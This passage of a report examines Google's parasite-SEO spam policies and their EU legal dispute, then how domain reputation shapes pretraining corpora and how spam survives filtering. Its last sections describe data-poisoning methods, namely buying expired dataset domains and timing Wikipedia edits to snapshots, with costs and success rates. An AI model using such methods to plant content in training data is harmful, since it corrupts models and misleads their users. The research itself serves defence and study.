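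Lofgren used a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to work out the ownership of Forbes Marketplace. Forbes had licensed its trademark to the company and at first held a 20% stake, which later rose to 39.53%. Forbes had one seat on the board, and Forbes's majority shareholder had another. Forbes claimed in the filing that the two seats gave it control. Lofgren doubts this because boards seldom run companies and other investors probably held seats too.

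In the first nine months of 2021, Forbes Marketplace had revenue of $22 million and earned $6.7 million before interest, tax and depreciation, a margin of about 30%. Ahrefs, an SEO software company, estimated that by 2024 Forbes Marketplace's three main sections received 27.3 million search visits a month, compared with 14 million for all of NerdWallet, a personal finance site founded in 2009.

Later revenue is guesswork. Lofgren projected $29 million for the whole of 2021, when the sections averaged roughly 3.4 million search visits a month, or about 70 cents a visit. Traffic had since risen to 27.7 million visits a month, including the betting section. At the same rate, revenue would be $29 million × 27.7/3.4, or about $236 million a year. Lofgren's "gut instinct" was $300–400 million, and other writers have since repeated that figure without the qualification. Only the 2021 accounts are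 firm, but they show that the business was profitable before most of its growth.

### Google's rules since March 2024

Google announced three new spam policies on March 5, 2024. One covers expired domain abuse, which Google defines as buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate rankings, with content of little or no value to users. Another covers scaled content abuse, which is producing many unoriginal pages mainly to improve rankings. This policy applies however the pages are produced, including with generative AI, by copying text from elsewhere or by hiring writers.

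Google's policy on site reputation abuse took effect two months later, on May 5. Google uses the term for third-party content published on a host site mainly to exploit the host's ranking signals. Forbes removed its coupon directory before the deadline. According to Rijo, the coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times stopped ranking a day after the deadline.

Google has changed how much weight it gives to the publisher's own involvement. Its policy first applied to third-party pages published "with little or no first-party oversight or involvement". In June 2024 Google warned that some white-label coupon services would break the rule, Search Engine Roundtable reported. In September, according to PPC Land, Google defined close oversight as the host directly producing unique content.

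On November 19, 2024, Google stopped accepting any involvement by the host site as a defence. It explained in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that it had looked at licensing agreements, white-label services and partial ownership, and had concluded that "no amount of first-party involvement" changed the third-party nature of the content. Forbes's stake in Forbes Marketplace is the kind of arrangement that no longer counts as a defence.

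Since August 2026, however, reviewers have had to ask whether a page had enough input, editorial oversight or contribution from the host to count as fully integrated with the main site. This requirement applies worldwide. Google presents it as a clarification, but in practice it makes the publisher's involvement relevant again.

Third-party content alone has never violated Google's site reputation abuse policy. Google defines such content broadly, to include work by freelancers and users. Google exempts press release services, news syndicated from other publications, forums and comment sections, opinion columns, properly marked affiliate links, and advertising features meant for the publication's own readers. Separate policies cover hacked pages and spam posted by users, so the fake support numbers on the University of Michigan's share drive would not count as site reputation abuse.

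It is hard to tell why a publisher put a page on its site. Google's reviewers consider several factors, none of which is decisive alone, including whether the page's design and quality match the rest of the site, whether anyone takes responsibility for the content, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. Google says it probably wouldn't act against a coupon section run with an outside company's help if the publisher links to it from the home page, selects the offers and handles complaints. It would probably take action over an unsigned article about CBD oil on a business publication's site if the site's menus didn't link to the article and the text duplicated a marketplace's own.

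In a November 2019 blog post, more than four years before Google's policy, the team at Microsoft's search engine Bing classed the leasing of subdomains and folders as a violation called "inorganic site structure". The team had noticed that the main site often had few links to the rented section and put them in obscure places. It concluded that the section was there to benefit from the site's ranking signals. Google uses the same kind of evidence to distinguish the coupon section from the CBD article.

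Google's general definition of spam now includes attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", which covers the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. It doesn't clearly cover Gemini, Google's separate assistant, and it doesn't apply to other companies' assistants. The site reputation policy describes consequences only for search results, so it is unclear whether AI answers can still draw on a page that Google has demoted.

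### How a manual action works

Google's systems can flag part of a site, but a person decides whether it violates the policy. If the reviewer finds a violation, Google applies a manual action, which lowers the pages in the results or removes them, and notifies the owner through Search Console. According to Search Engine Roundtable, this was still the only way Google enforced the policy in November 2024, although it planned to automate enforcement. Rijo reports that Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, said automation was delayed because Google wanted to be very careful.

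A manual action under this policy affects only the flagged pages, so a newspaper that rents out a casino section keeps the rankings of its news. However, a large number of valid copyright removal requests can lead Google to lower the ranking of a site's other content. A school whose upload folder fills with pirated videos could therefore lose rankings for its own pages.

To get the penalty lifted, the owner has to fix the problem and then ask Google to reconsider. One fix is a "noindex" tag, an instruction in a page's code that tells search engines not to list it. Moving the pages to another folder or subdomain of the same site doesn't count as a fix, and Google may treat it as evasion and penalize more of the site. Moving them to another established site creates the same problem there.

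Moving the content to a new domain with no reputation is usually acceptable, as long as the old site doesn't redirect visitors there. Any links from the old site must carry a "nofollow" label, which asks search engines not to count them. Ordinary links would restore some of the reputation the move was supposed to remove.

### Demoting a section and cutting off its reputation

Google also has systems that can treat a section of a site as a standalone site. In November 2024, the company described these systems as separate from its spam policy and meant for sections that are independent of the main site or starkly different from it. A section may lose traffic when it stops benefiting from site-wide signals, but Google says this is not a demotion.

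An invented example shows the difference between demotion and separation. Suppose a page's ranking score is its own merit plus its site's reputation. An independent review site scores 60 in total. A newspaper with a reputation worth 50 points hosts a thin casino page with a merit of 20 and a useful coupon section with a merit of 55. Demotion subtracts 60 points. Separation replaces the newspaper's 50 points with the reputation each section has earned for itself, say 5 for the casino page and 15 for the coupons.

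| Treatment | Casino page | Coupon section | Independent site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherits the newspaper's reputation | 70 | 105 | 60 |
| Demoted | 10 | 45 | 60 |
| Separated from the newspaper | 25 | 70 | 60 |

Demotion and separation both put the casino page below the independent site. Demotion also puts the coupons below it, even though they are better than anything the independent site offers, while separation leaves them on top. Wrongly separating a good section therefore does less damage than wrongly demoting it.

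Separation is a weaker deterrent, though, because a publisher caught trying parasite SEO loses only an advantage it hadn't earned. Google also says that a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals and that its systems learn to rank the section independently "over time". Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that Google gives no timetable. At 70 cents a visit, a section with a million search visits a month would bring in about $700,000 for each month its old ranking lasted.

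### What happened to the traffic

The most detailed public figures on the effect of the rules come from companies that sell marketing services. *From 23.6M to 11K* (Halevi, 2026) collects Ahrefs estimates of US search traffic for product-review sites that used either outside companies or their own staff to produce content.

| Site or section | Content, as Halevi classes it | Peak monthly visits | February 2026 | Share of peak |
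|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes Advisor | Outside company | 23.6 million | 2.28 million | 10% |
| CNN Underscored | Outside company | 3.2 million | 1.26 million | 39% |
| WSJ Buy Side | Mixed | About 1.7 million | 384,000 | 23% |
| Time Stamped | Outside company | 3.0 million | 0 (closed) | 0% |
| Wirecutter (New York Times) | In-house | 15.9 million | 8.0 million | 50% |
| The Strategist (New York magazine) | In-house | 3.82 million | 662,000 | 17% |
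| NerdWallet | In-house | 25.1 million | 7.8 million | 31% |

The last column shows that The Strategist, which had no penalty, kept a smaller share of its peak traffic than CNN Underscored, which Google had almost entirely removed from its index. This doesn't support Halevi's view that the numbers leave little room for debate. Halevi attributes the later decline of the in-house sites to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places in its results. If that is right, the summaries must have reduced traffic to the penalized sites too.

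The timing is much better evidence. CNN Underscored fell from 3.2 million monthly visits to 945 within a month of a reported manual action in November 2024, when only ten of its pages remained in Google's index. Wirecutter and The Strategist were gaining visitors at the time, so a general loss of interest in product reviews can't explain the drop.

Forbes Advisor's decline is harder to interpret. Its visits fell from 23.6 million to under 11,000 in three months, but Google has never confirmed a manual action. BuzzStream's *The Rise, Fall, and Recovery of Forbes Advisor (Study)* reports that the section had already lost about 8 million visits in March 2024, when Google made a general update to its ranking system. Fortune Recommends, a similar section of the business magazine Fortune, fell in search results for nearly 400,000 queries in October 2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *Did Google Hit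 Fortune Recommends With A Search Penalty* quotes the SEO analyst Glenn Gabe, who couldn't tell whether a person or an algorithm was responsible.

The Ahrefs figures may also overstate the losses. EMARKETER's *Google updates rules on product-review site rankings in search* cites a Wall Street Journal report that traffic to CNN Underscored and Buy Side fell by more than 25% in the year to January 2025, far less than the near-total loss Ahrefs shows for CNN. Both could be accurate if many readers reach these sections from the publisher's home page or newsletters instead of from Google.

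Measuring how much parasite SEO searchers still see would require counting the third-party pages among the top results for a fixed set of queries, before and after enforcement. Visits to a handful of famous sites don't show this, and the trade press reports are closer to snapshots. When penalties reached Europe in January 2025, Search Engine Land reported that the many news websites once at the top of one set of coupon results had disappeared. An SEO specialist quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) saw all but one of the white-label sections disappear from a set of Italian results. Neither report measures what replaced them. These sources also contain no figures on expired domains or mass-produced pages, so they can't show whether Google's other two policies reduced either.

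### The dispute in Europe

The European penalties led to a legal dispute under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that regulates "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. According to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google*, Google Search had to comply with the DMA by March 7, 2024. Google had announced its site reputation policy two days earlier.

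In April 2025 a German media company, ActMeraki, complained to the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Three associations of European publishers had raised similar objections. A German court dismissed a similar claim against Google before the Commission acted. Google's brief account of the ruling, in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, says the court found the company's policy "valid, reasonable, and applied consistently". It does not give the court's name or the date of the ruling, so it is hard to tell how far the court's reasoning would apply to the DMA.

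The Commission opened its investigation on November 13, 2025. Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy*, explains that the two provisions at issue are Article 6(12), which requires Google to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, and Article 6(5), which applies the same standard to ranking. A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements. The Commission hoped to finish within a year.

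Google gained a further reason to settle on July 23, 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found, in a separate case, that its parent company, Alphabet, had broken Article 6(5) by ranking its own shopping, flight and hotel services more favourably. Five weeks later, Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced a change to the spam policy "following discussion with the European Commission". *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the change was meant to settle the investigation.

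Since August 30, 2026, manual actions under the policy have not affected results for people searching in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google may instead separate the section from the main site so that it eventually ranks on its own. Google also promised to lift existing manual actions for searchers in the EEA. It may later separate the sections those actions covered, but not automatically. Publishers in the EEA get a faster reconsideration process with fuller reasons, and eligible sites that still disagree can go to mediation.

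Whether the penalty applies depends on the searcher's location, not the publisher's. An American magazine escapes it in searches made in Madrid, and a Spanish newspaper can still lose readers in Mexico. Because the same page can rank differently in the two places, researchers could compare the remedies by following a penalized section in Madrid and Mexico City. This could show how long separation takes to have an effect, if it has one. They would have to allow for differences in language, local competition and what people search for.

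According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, the Commission welcomed the change and considered it consistent with the DMA, but said it would monitor how Google applied it. Press coverage up to mid-September reported no fine and no formal end to the case. Google's published rules still included the European exception in late November 2026, after the Commission's target date for finishing the case.

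### Spam or ordinary business

Publishers argue that coupons, reviews and sponsored articles help pay for journalism, and that Google is in effect telling them whom to employ. Kirkwood quotes Richard Reeves of the Association of Online Publishers, who describes a vicious circle in which publishers with falling revenue replace staff with freelancers and look for new sources of income, but then can't use the freelancers for that work. Reeves mentions an unnamed publisher that dropped its outside coupon suppliers and did all the work itself, but still received a penalty and never regained its traffic.

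Google replies that freelance work and affiliate links don't break the policy on their own, and that publishers can move the pages to a new domain. Most publishers would have to start again there without visitors from search. That loss is real, but it also suggests that the pages depended on the newspaper's reputation. The unnamed publisher's story is a better objection. If it is accurate, Google penalized coupons that were no longer third-party content, and the fault lay in Google's review process.

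The Commission is more concerned with Google's power than with the quality of coupon pages. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes its view that the policy affects "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise" their sites. A legal business model can fail because Google disapproves of it, and publishers have no other comparable source of readers.

Google's best answer is that a search engine can't let sites pay for a better ranking. If it did, a lender with a bad product could outrank an honest competitor by renting space on a respected site, and readers would trust the page because of the site's name. This argument is convincing for payday loans but less so for a competent mattress review, which might deserve a high ranking wherever it appears. Publishers also have a ranking advantage to rent out only because Google presumes that pages on a domain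 are alike. Treating a section separately from the rest of its site removes that presumption without declaring the section's contents spam. This meets much of the Commission's objection and still prevents sites from paying for a better ranking.

Thomas Höppner, the complainants' lawyer, suspects another motive. He says Google launched its own coupon services right after penalizing its rivals. The surge at Wirecutter and The Strategist suggests that other publishers picked up many of the lost visitors, at least at first. AI Overviews have since made it easier for Google to keep readers on its own pages, and the Commission's July decision shows that Google has favoured its own services elsewhere. Neither fact proves that Google introduced the spam policy to benefit its own services.

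Some harsh critics of Google took its side. Lofgren, who had blamed Google for letting Forbes dominate its results, accused the EU of protecting media companies that "sell out their brands to spam the internet". PPC Land contrasts the treatment of these companies with that of small independent sites, some of which lost up to 95% of their traffic after Google's Helpful Content Update of September 2023, a ranking change meant to reward useful pages. It cites an analysis by the SEO company Moz in which the sites that lost traffic had an average brand score of 37, compared with 50 to 52 for those that didn't.

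PPC Land concludes that the update ranked sites by brand rather than content, but well-known sites may also have had better pages on average. The Commission could fairly respond that harm from a different update has no bearing on whether these penalties were lawful. Still, independent sites have a direct interest in the outcome, and the European remedy helps them less than the one it replaced. In the invented example, the independent review site ranks third when the newspaper's sections inherit its reputation, second when Google treats the sections separately, and first when Google demotes them.

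## How domain signals shape what goes into training data

Search engines use a domain's reputation to rank pages, but people who build pretraining corpora make little use of it once a crawler has fetched the pages. If an outsider uploads a PDF with a fake support number to example.edu, the university's reputation makes a crawler more likely to fetch the file. The corpus builder then checks the domain against a list of banned domains and runs the text through several filters. If the file passes, the builder usually discards its URL before training.

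### What the crawler fetches

Common Crawl supplies the raw pages for most public training corpora. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on filtered Common Crawl data.

Baack also interviewed Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer about how the organisation chooses pages to crawl. It keeps a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion entries in August 2023, and selects a few billion for each crawl. The choice depends mainly on harmonic centrality, which is high for domains that many others can reach in a few links. A high score gets a domain into the crawl and lets the crawler fetch more of its pages. Common Crawl gives each address its domain's score, then adjusts it to favour addresses it has never fetched or hasn't fetched recently.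 It raises or lowers the minimum score until the list of addresses is the right length.

Under these rules, a new PDF on example.edu starts with the university's score and probably gains points for being new. The same PDF on a domain registered last week would start with almost no score. The crawler still has to find the file through a link or a sitemap, which is a list of pages that a site offers to crawlers. Spammers already plant links to their pages so search engines will find them, and Common Crawl can follow the same links.

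Common Crawl never copies a whole site. In February 2026 it took an average of about 57 pages per domain, though it takes far more from large, well-linked sites. The invented university has 1,000,000 pages, of which 2,000 are injected. If Common Crawl took 20,000 of the university's pages at random, about 40 would be injected, and its preference for new addresses could raise that number. Some reputable sites, such as The New York Times and Facebook, contribute little or nothing because they block the crawler.

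Spam is the only problem that Common Crawl's staff correct by hand during a crawl. They worry mainly about large groups of linked junk pages that can trap the crawler. A few thousand spam pages on a university's site wouldn't trap it, so the staff have no obvious reason to notice them.

Well-linked domains also return in crawl after crawl. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, model the web as a permanent core and a changing shell. Every crawl includes the whole core but only a fraction c of the shell. If the core makes up a share κ of all domains, its share of one crawl is

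κ / (κ + (1 − κ)c)

If κ is 20% and c is 25%, both invented values, the core supplies half of the crawl. Builders usually combine several crawls, so a page on a core domain has several chances to get in if it stays online. Paris and colleagues, who work for Common Crawl, point out that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

Marketers have begun to track these scores. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) describes a free tool that shows the rankings of about 18 million domains. Burns, who also works for Common Crawl, suggests that marketers look for links from well-connected sites. If they do, links from hacked government sites may attract people who want a place in training data as well as in search results. It isn't clear how much they would gain. The highest-scoring domains are among those that AI systems cite most, but Burns thinks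 genuine authority is probably the main reason.

### Blocklists remove whole domains

After the crawl, most builders use the domain directly only to remove pages. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a new English corpus that started with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of Common Crawl data. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult domains then removed 2.3 billion of those, or about 5.5%. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model whose developers block domains known to be malicious.

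Address rules can also serve purposes unrelated to trust. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) built a European Portuguese corpus and used such rules to cut 5.4 billion entries to 3.4 billion, mainly to exclude Brazilian pages.

Few builders would block all of example.edu to remove some spam PDFs, so its injected pages usually get past the blocklist. Expired domains cause a different problem. Suppose a school's domain lapsed in 2020 and a casino promoter bought it. A corpus that combines crawls from 2013 to 2024 could contain pages from both owners. A blocklist without dates will either remove both owners' pages or keep them all.

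Removing duplicates may do more than blocklists against mass-produced spam, whichever site hosts it. A spammer who fills one template with 30,000 sets of keywords creates many near-copies, and a filter for near-duplicates can reduce them to a few. But the filter would not remove a single, carefully written fake support page.

### Filters that judge the text

According to the published descriptions of the main open corpora, none of the filters listed in this table gives a page credit for its domain ending, despite the common belief that training-data filters trust .gov and .edu addresses. Crawl priority does affect every corpus in the table, because they all draw on Common Crawl.

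| Corpus | Use of the domain after the crawl | Signals from the page itself |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | URL filter | Language, repetition, text-quality rules, near-duplicates |
| FineWeb-Edu | Same as FineWeb | FineWeb's filters, then a score for educational value |
| DCLM-Baseline | Only what comes with rules borrowed from RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus | Text-quality rules, duplicates, a learned quality score |
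| Nemotron-CC | None listed | Language, duplicates, scores for educational value and informativeness |
| Dolma 3 | URL blocklists | Length, symbols, repetition, language, a learned quality score, topic |
| CuraWeb | URL blocklist | Language, duplicates, selection for quality and variety |

The entries for FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline are based on *Anti-AI in the Wild*, and the one for Nemotron-CC is based on *daVinci-LLM* (2026). The open model Olmo 3 was trained on the Dolma 3 corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which tests whether planted comments survive such filters, lists Dolma 3's main processing steps. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers also sort web pages into 480 groups, by 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. Classifiers assign the topic and quality level from the page's text, so a page's group doesn't depend on who owns the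 site.

The "Edu" in FineWeb-Edu refers to educational text from any domain, not to .edu sites. A classifier scores each page from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a casino advertisement should get the same low score on a university's site as on a casino's. A .edu site may still have more pages in the corpus because many sites link to it and its pages tend to be educational. A well-linked .com site with similar pages would have the same advantages.

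This correction applies only to builders who publish their methods. Baack notes that OpenAI gave no information about GPT-4's training data and that Meta gave none about Llama 2's. Companies like these could favour particular domains without outsiders knowing.

A quality score measures how closely a page resembles text that the dataset's builders like. *FLUX* (2026) reports that the classifier for DCLM-Baseline was trained on OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5. OpenHermes is a collection of instructions and answers, many of them written by AI, and ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A clear, friendly page about how to call an airline's support line could therefore score well even if the phone number belongs to a scammer.

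Quality filters can also accept deliberately bad text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that the DCLM-Baseline classifier rated 89.7% of the output of Iocaine, a program that generates nonsense to waste crawlers' time, as good enough to keep. The language and text-quality filters that run before the classifier removed all of it. But one common set of quality rules accepted some poisoned documents more often than the clean versions, because the poisoning lengthened short documents or replaced a brief refusal with a fluent answer.

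None of this requires checking facts. *CORTEX* (2026) compares several of these pipelines. It marks DCLM and C4, an older Google corpus, as not assessing factual accuracy, and gives FineWeb and Nemotron-CC at most partial credit. Checking a company's support number would also be hard, since the best evidence is usually its own website.

Mistakes in one corpus can spread to others. *OPEN-1B* (2026) fully documents the training run of a small model. Most of the model's 450 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) came from DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. The developers kept only the FineWeb-Edu pages with an educational score of at least 3, but otherwise relied on the original builders' quality filters. An injected page that passed those filters would face little further checking.

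### Hand-picked sources

Some dataset builders choose their sources before they look at individual pages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a dataset of eight terabytes of text from 30 openly licensed sources, including research papers, books and encyclopedias. Two seven-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size trained with similar amounts of computing.

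*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens in which government sources have their own category. When an earlier version came out, Willison (2024) listed 388 billion tokens of government financial and legal documents, about 19% of the total. But the builders selected all their sources because the text was out of copyright or permissively licensed, which doesn't make it accurate.

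How the builder obtains the documents matters as much as who published them. A crawl of a government domain could pick up both a parliament's official archive of laws and a PDF that a stranger uploaded through a web form. The archive itself probably won't include that PDF. Choosing a source also doesn't help much if anyone can write for it. Willison's list includes Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, so the builders still depend on those sites' moderators.

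### Training with the address in view

Most developers discard a page's URL and train the model only on the text. In URL conditioning, developers put the URL before the text as context and train the model to predict the text but not the URL.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from the DCLM dataset. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. The model averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model trained without domain names scored 55.7% on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Adding the names therefore reduced the data needed by a third, although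 the researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a larger saving in training data, but under narrower conditions. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu. For one model, they put the full URL before 90% of the documents and mixed in the other 10% without URLs throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, it matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. But the improvement appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the model trained with URLs scored 46.9% after 100 billion tokens, and the ordinary one scored 46.7%.

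Fan and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' method and got no improvement. They suggest that differences in data, models and testing software may explain this. Two groups have found that addresses can speed up training, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Both groups also tested what information about a source the model needs. The second column of results comes from a follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025). The two columns use different tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

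| Text placed before each document | Gao and colleagues, average score | Follow-up, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 | 47.7 |
| Domain name | 56.7 | 47.2 |
| Domain ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 | not tested |
| Path only (the part after the domain) | not tested | 46.9 |
| Random code that stands for the domain | 56.7 | not tested |
| Detailed quality score | not tested | 47.3 |

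The random code worked as well as the real domain name, so the benefit came from showing the model which documents shared a source, rather than from a recognizable name such as Wikipedia or a university's. The domain ending alone helped less, probably because "org" groups millions of unrelated sites together. Many of the differences in the table are only a few tenths of a point, though, which is too small to rank the methods reliably.

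Adding a web address to a question can change how a model trained this way answers, even if the address is invented. On a test of common sense without worked examples, Gao and colleagues' model scored 54.7% with no address. Putting the trivia site factmonster.com before the questions raised the score to 60.9%, while boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. The model had evidently learned to associate different sites with different kinds of text.

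### Spam under a trusted address

None of these studies tested what a model learns when spam appears under a trusted address, so the effect has to be inferred. In ordinary training, the model sees the fake support number without the example.edu address. The university's reputation may have helped the PDF get into the corpus, but nothing in the training text directly distinguishes it from the same text on an unknown site.

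URL conditioning could change this. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to give more weight to documents from useful sources. If so, it might learn a false number more readily under example.edu, where nearly everything else is genuine, than under a domain full of scams. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that URLs help the model organize its training data without teaching it which sources are good. The random codes don't show which explanation is right, because a model could learn that a group of documents is useful without being given the group's real name.

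Full addresses might reduce the danger. A path such as /uploads/free-casino-bonus.pdf distinguishes the spam from the university's lecture notes, which share its domain name. In the follow-up by Fan and colleagues, training with full addresses also made it easier to tell good documents from poor ones by examining the model's internal state. That may help with crude spam, but a fake support page with an innocent file name would still look like the rest of the site.

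Researchers could test whether URL conditioning passes on a domain's reputation by adding invented facts to a corpus. They could place some facts on domains with mostly reliable pages, others on domains full of spam and the rest on domains that appear only once. After training, they would ask the model about each fact without giving a URL. If the model recalled the facts from reliable domains better, and a model trained without URLs did not, the effect would come from URL conditioning.

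### Spam that survives cleaning

The best evidence of spam in training data comes from Chinese text, and some of that evidence is in the models' vocabularies. Developers build a vocabulary by repeatedly merging pieces of text that often occur together in a large sample, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in that sample.

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the vocabulary OpenAI used from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Experts checked every token of more than two Chinese characters, searching the web when the meaning was unclear. They classed 773 of these tokens, or 46.6%, as polluted, including 459 about online gambling and 219 about pornography. The vocabulary of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had no polluted tokens, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3's had 17.

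This shows that the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary contained a lot of spam. It is weaker evidence that the spam ended up in the training data. GPT-4o could correctly explain only 43.7% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88.0% of normal ones. Zhang and colleagues think the model saw the phrases in pretraining but not in later stages. OpenAI may instead have built the vocabulary from a dirtier sample and then cleaned the text before training. OpenAI hasn't published the data, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

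*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) directly examined 11 open Chinese corpora and the Chinese part of six Common Crawl snapshots, each from February. The researchers sampled each corpus, built a vocabulary from the sample and counted the tokens. A language model then used web search results to sort the tokens into categories, and its labels matched those of human experts on 97.3% of a test set.

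| Common Crawl snapshot | All pollution | Adult content | Online gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.4% | 24.7% | 5.3% |
| 2022 | 61.9% | 54.5% | 1.1% |
| 2023 | 62.9% | 55.9% | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 34.8% | 28.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 38.0% | 30.5% | 0.7% |
| 2026 | 79.5% | 68.7% | 0.2% |

The audit's percentages are shares of tokens, not pages, and it counts only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, which leaves out most ordinary words. The 2025 study put pollution in mC4, a multilingual Google corpus, at about 2% of the Chinese text, while the audit's figure is 25.4%. The different ways of counting probably explain most of the gap. "Pollution" also includes phrases that legitimate sites use, such as "watch online" and the name of the popular game Honor of Kings. The figures change a lot from year to year, but with one snapshot a year it is hard to separate a trend from a change in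 which sites Common Crawl happened to fetch.

The comparison between corpora is more useful because the same method applies to all of them. Pollution ranged from 83.4% in OSCAR, which its makers publish as raw material, to 0.5% in WuDao, a Chinese corpus cleaned with fixed rules. CulturaX combines data from OSCAR and mC4, the two most polluted corpora, but its pollution was 3.4% after its builders filtered addresses and text and removed duplicates. In ChineseWebText, keeping only pages with high quality scores reduced pollution from 2.35% to 0.50%. Cleaning therefore removes most of this spam but leaves some even in the cleanest corpora.

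The remaining spam is hard to list in advance. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 corpora, 96% appeared in only one corpus. Gambling sites in particular keep changing their brand names, so a list of banned words soon goes out of date. The researchers warn against applying their percentages to other languages. English spam tends to use phrases made of several ordinary words, which a count of single tokens would miss.

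### The missing count of hacked sites

Neither study shows how much of the spam came from hacked reputable sites, because both count tokens without breaking them down by host. Most of the spam may have come from ordinary pornography and gambling websites.

In their 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page in mC4 with normal main text but gambling phrases at the beginning and end. The name of one lottery game appeared 67 times. These phrases resemble the hidden text on defaced Indonesian websites, but the researchers didn't establish that anyone had hacked the site. Its owner might have sold the space, or a spammer might have copied a news article to make a gambling page look respectable.

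No published study appears to have counted pages from hacked reputable sites in a pretraining corpus, although much of the data needed is public. UpGuard collected copyright requests that list URLs on government and education domains. Common Crawl has a searchable index of the URLs it has fetched, and FineWeb-Edu keeps the URL of each document. Researchers could look up those URLs from the requests in both, then read the stored text to see whether it was spam.

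The result would be a minimum, since the requests miss many kinds of spam, and cloaking may have hidden other pages from Common Crawl. It would still show whether injected pages on trusted domains get through the filters more often than similar spam elsewhere.

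## How much injected text reaches a training set and what it does to a model

Researchers have estimated an attacker's odds of getting text into a training corpus, but nobody has counted the pages from hacked universities in one. Data poisoning means placing content where it will enter a training set or search index in order to change a model's output. To poison a pretraining corpus, an outsider has to get text onto a web page, and the page has to reach the corpus with that text intact. The chance of this happening for any one page is called the inclusion probability. The planted text then has to affect a model that is also trained on billions of ordinary documents.

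### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculates the cost of planting content in ten datasets of captioned images. The publishers of these datasets distribute a list of image addresses and captions, but not the images, partly to save storage and avoid copyright trouble. Each user of the list downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can choose which images later users receive from it.

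In August 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought enough expired domains to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each dataset. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, would have cost at most $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

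The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered image requests with a "not found" error and logged who sent them. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then tried the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, with a single unrelated picture. A model trained on this altered copy gave the picture the attacker's label in six of the ten cases.

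Carlini and colleagues' second attack used Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but builders of training data use snapshots, which Wikipedia takes twice a month by copying articles in a fixed order. The researchers could use earlier snapshots to predict, to within about 30 minutes, when Wikipedia would copy a given article. About a third of corrections take more than an hour, so a well-timed edit has a fair chance of being copied into the snapshot, where it stays permanently. They estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate ignores the blocks and rate limits that a real attacker would face.

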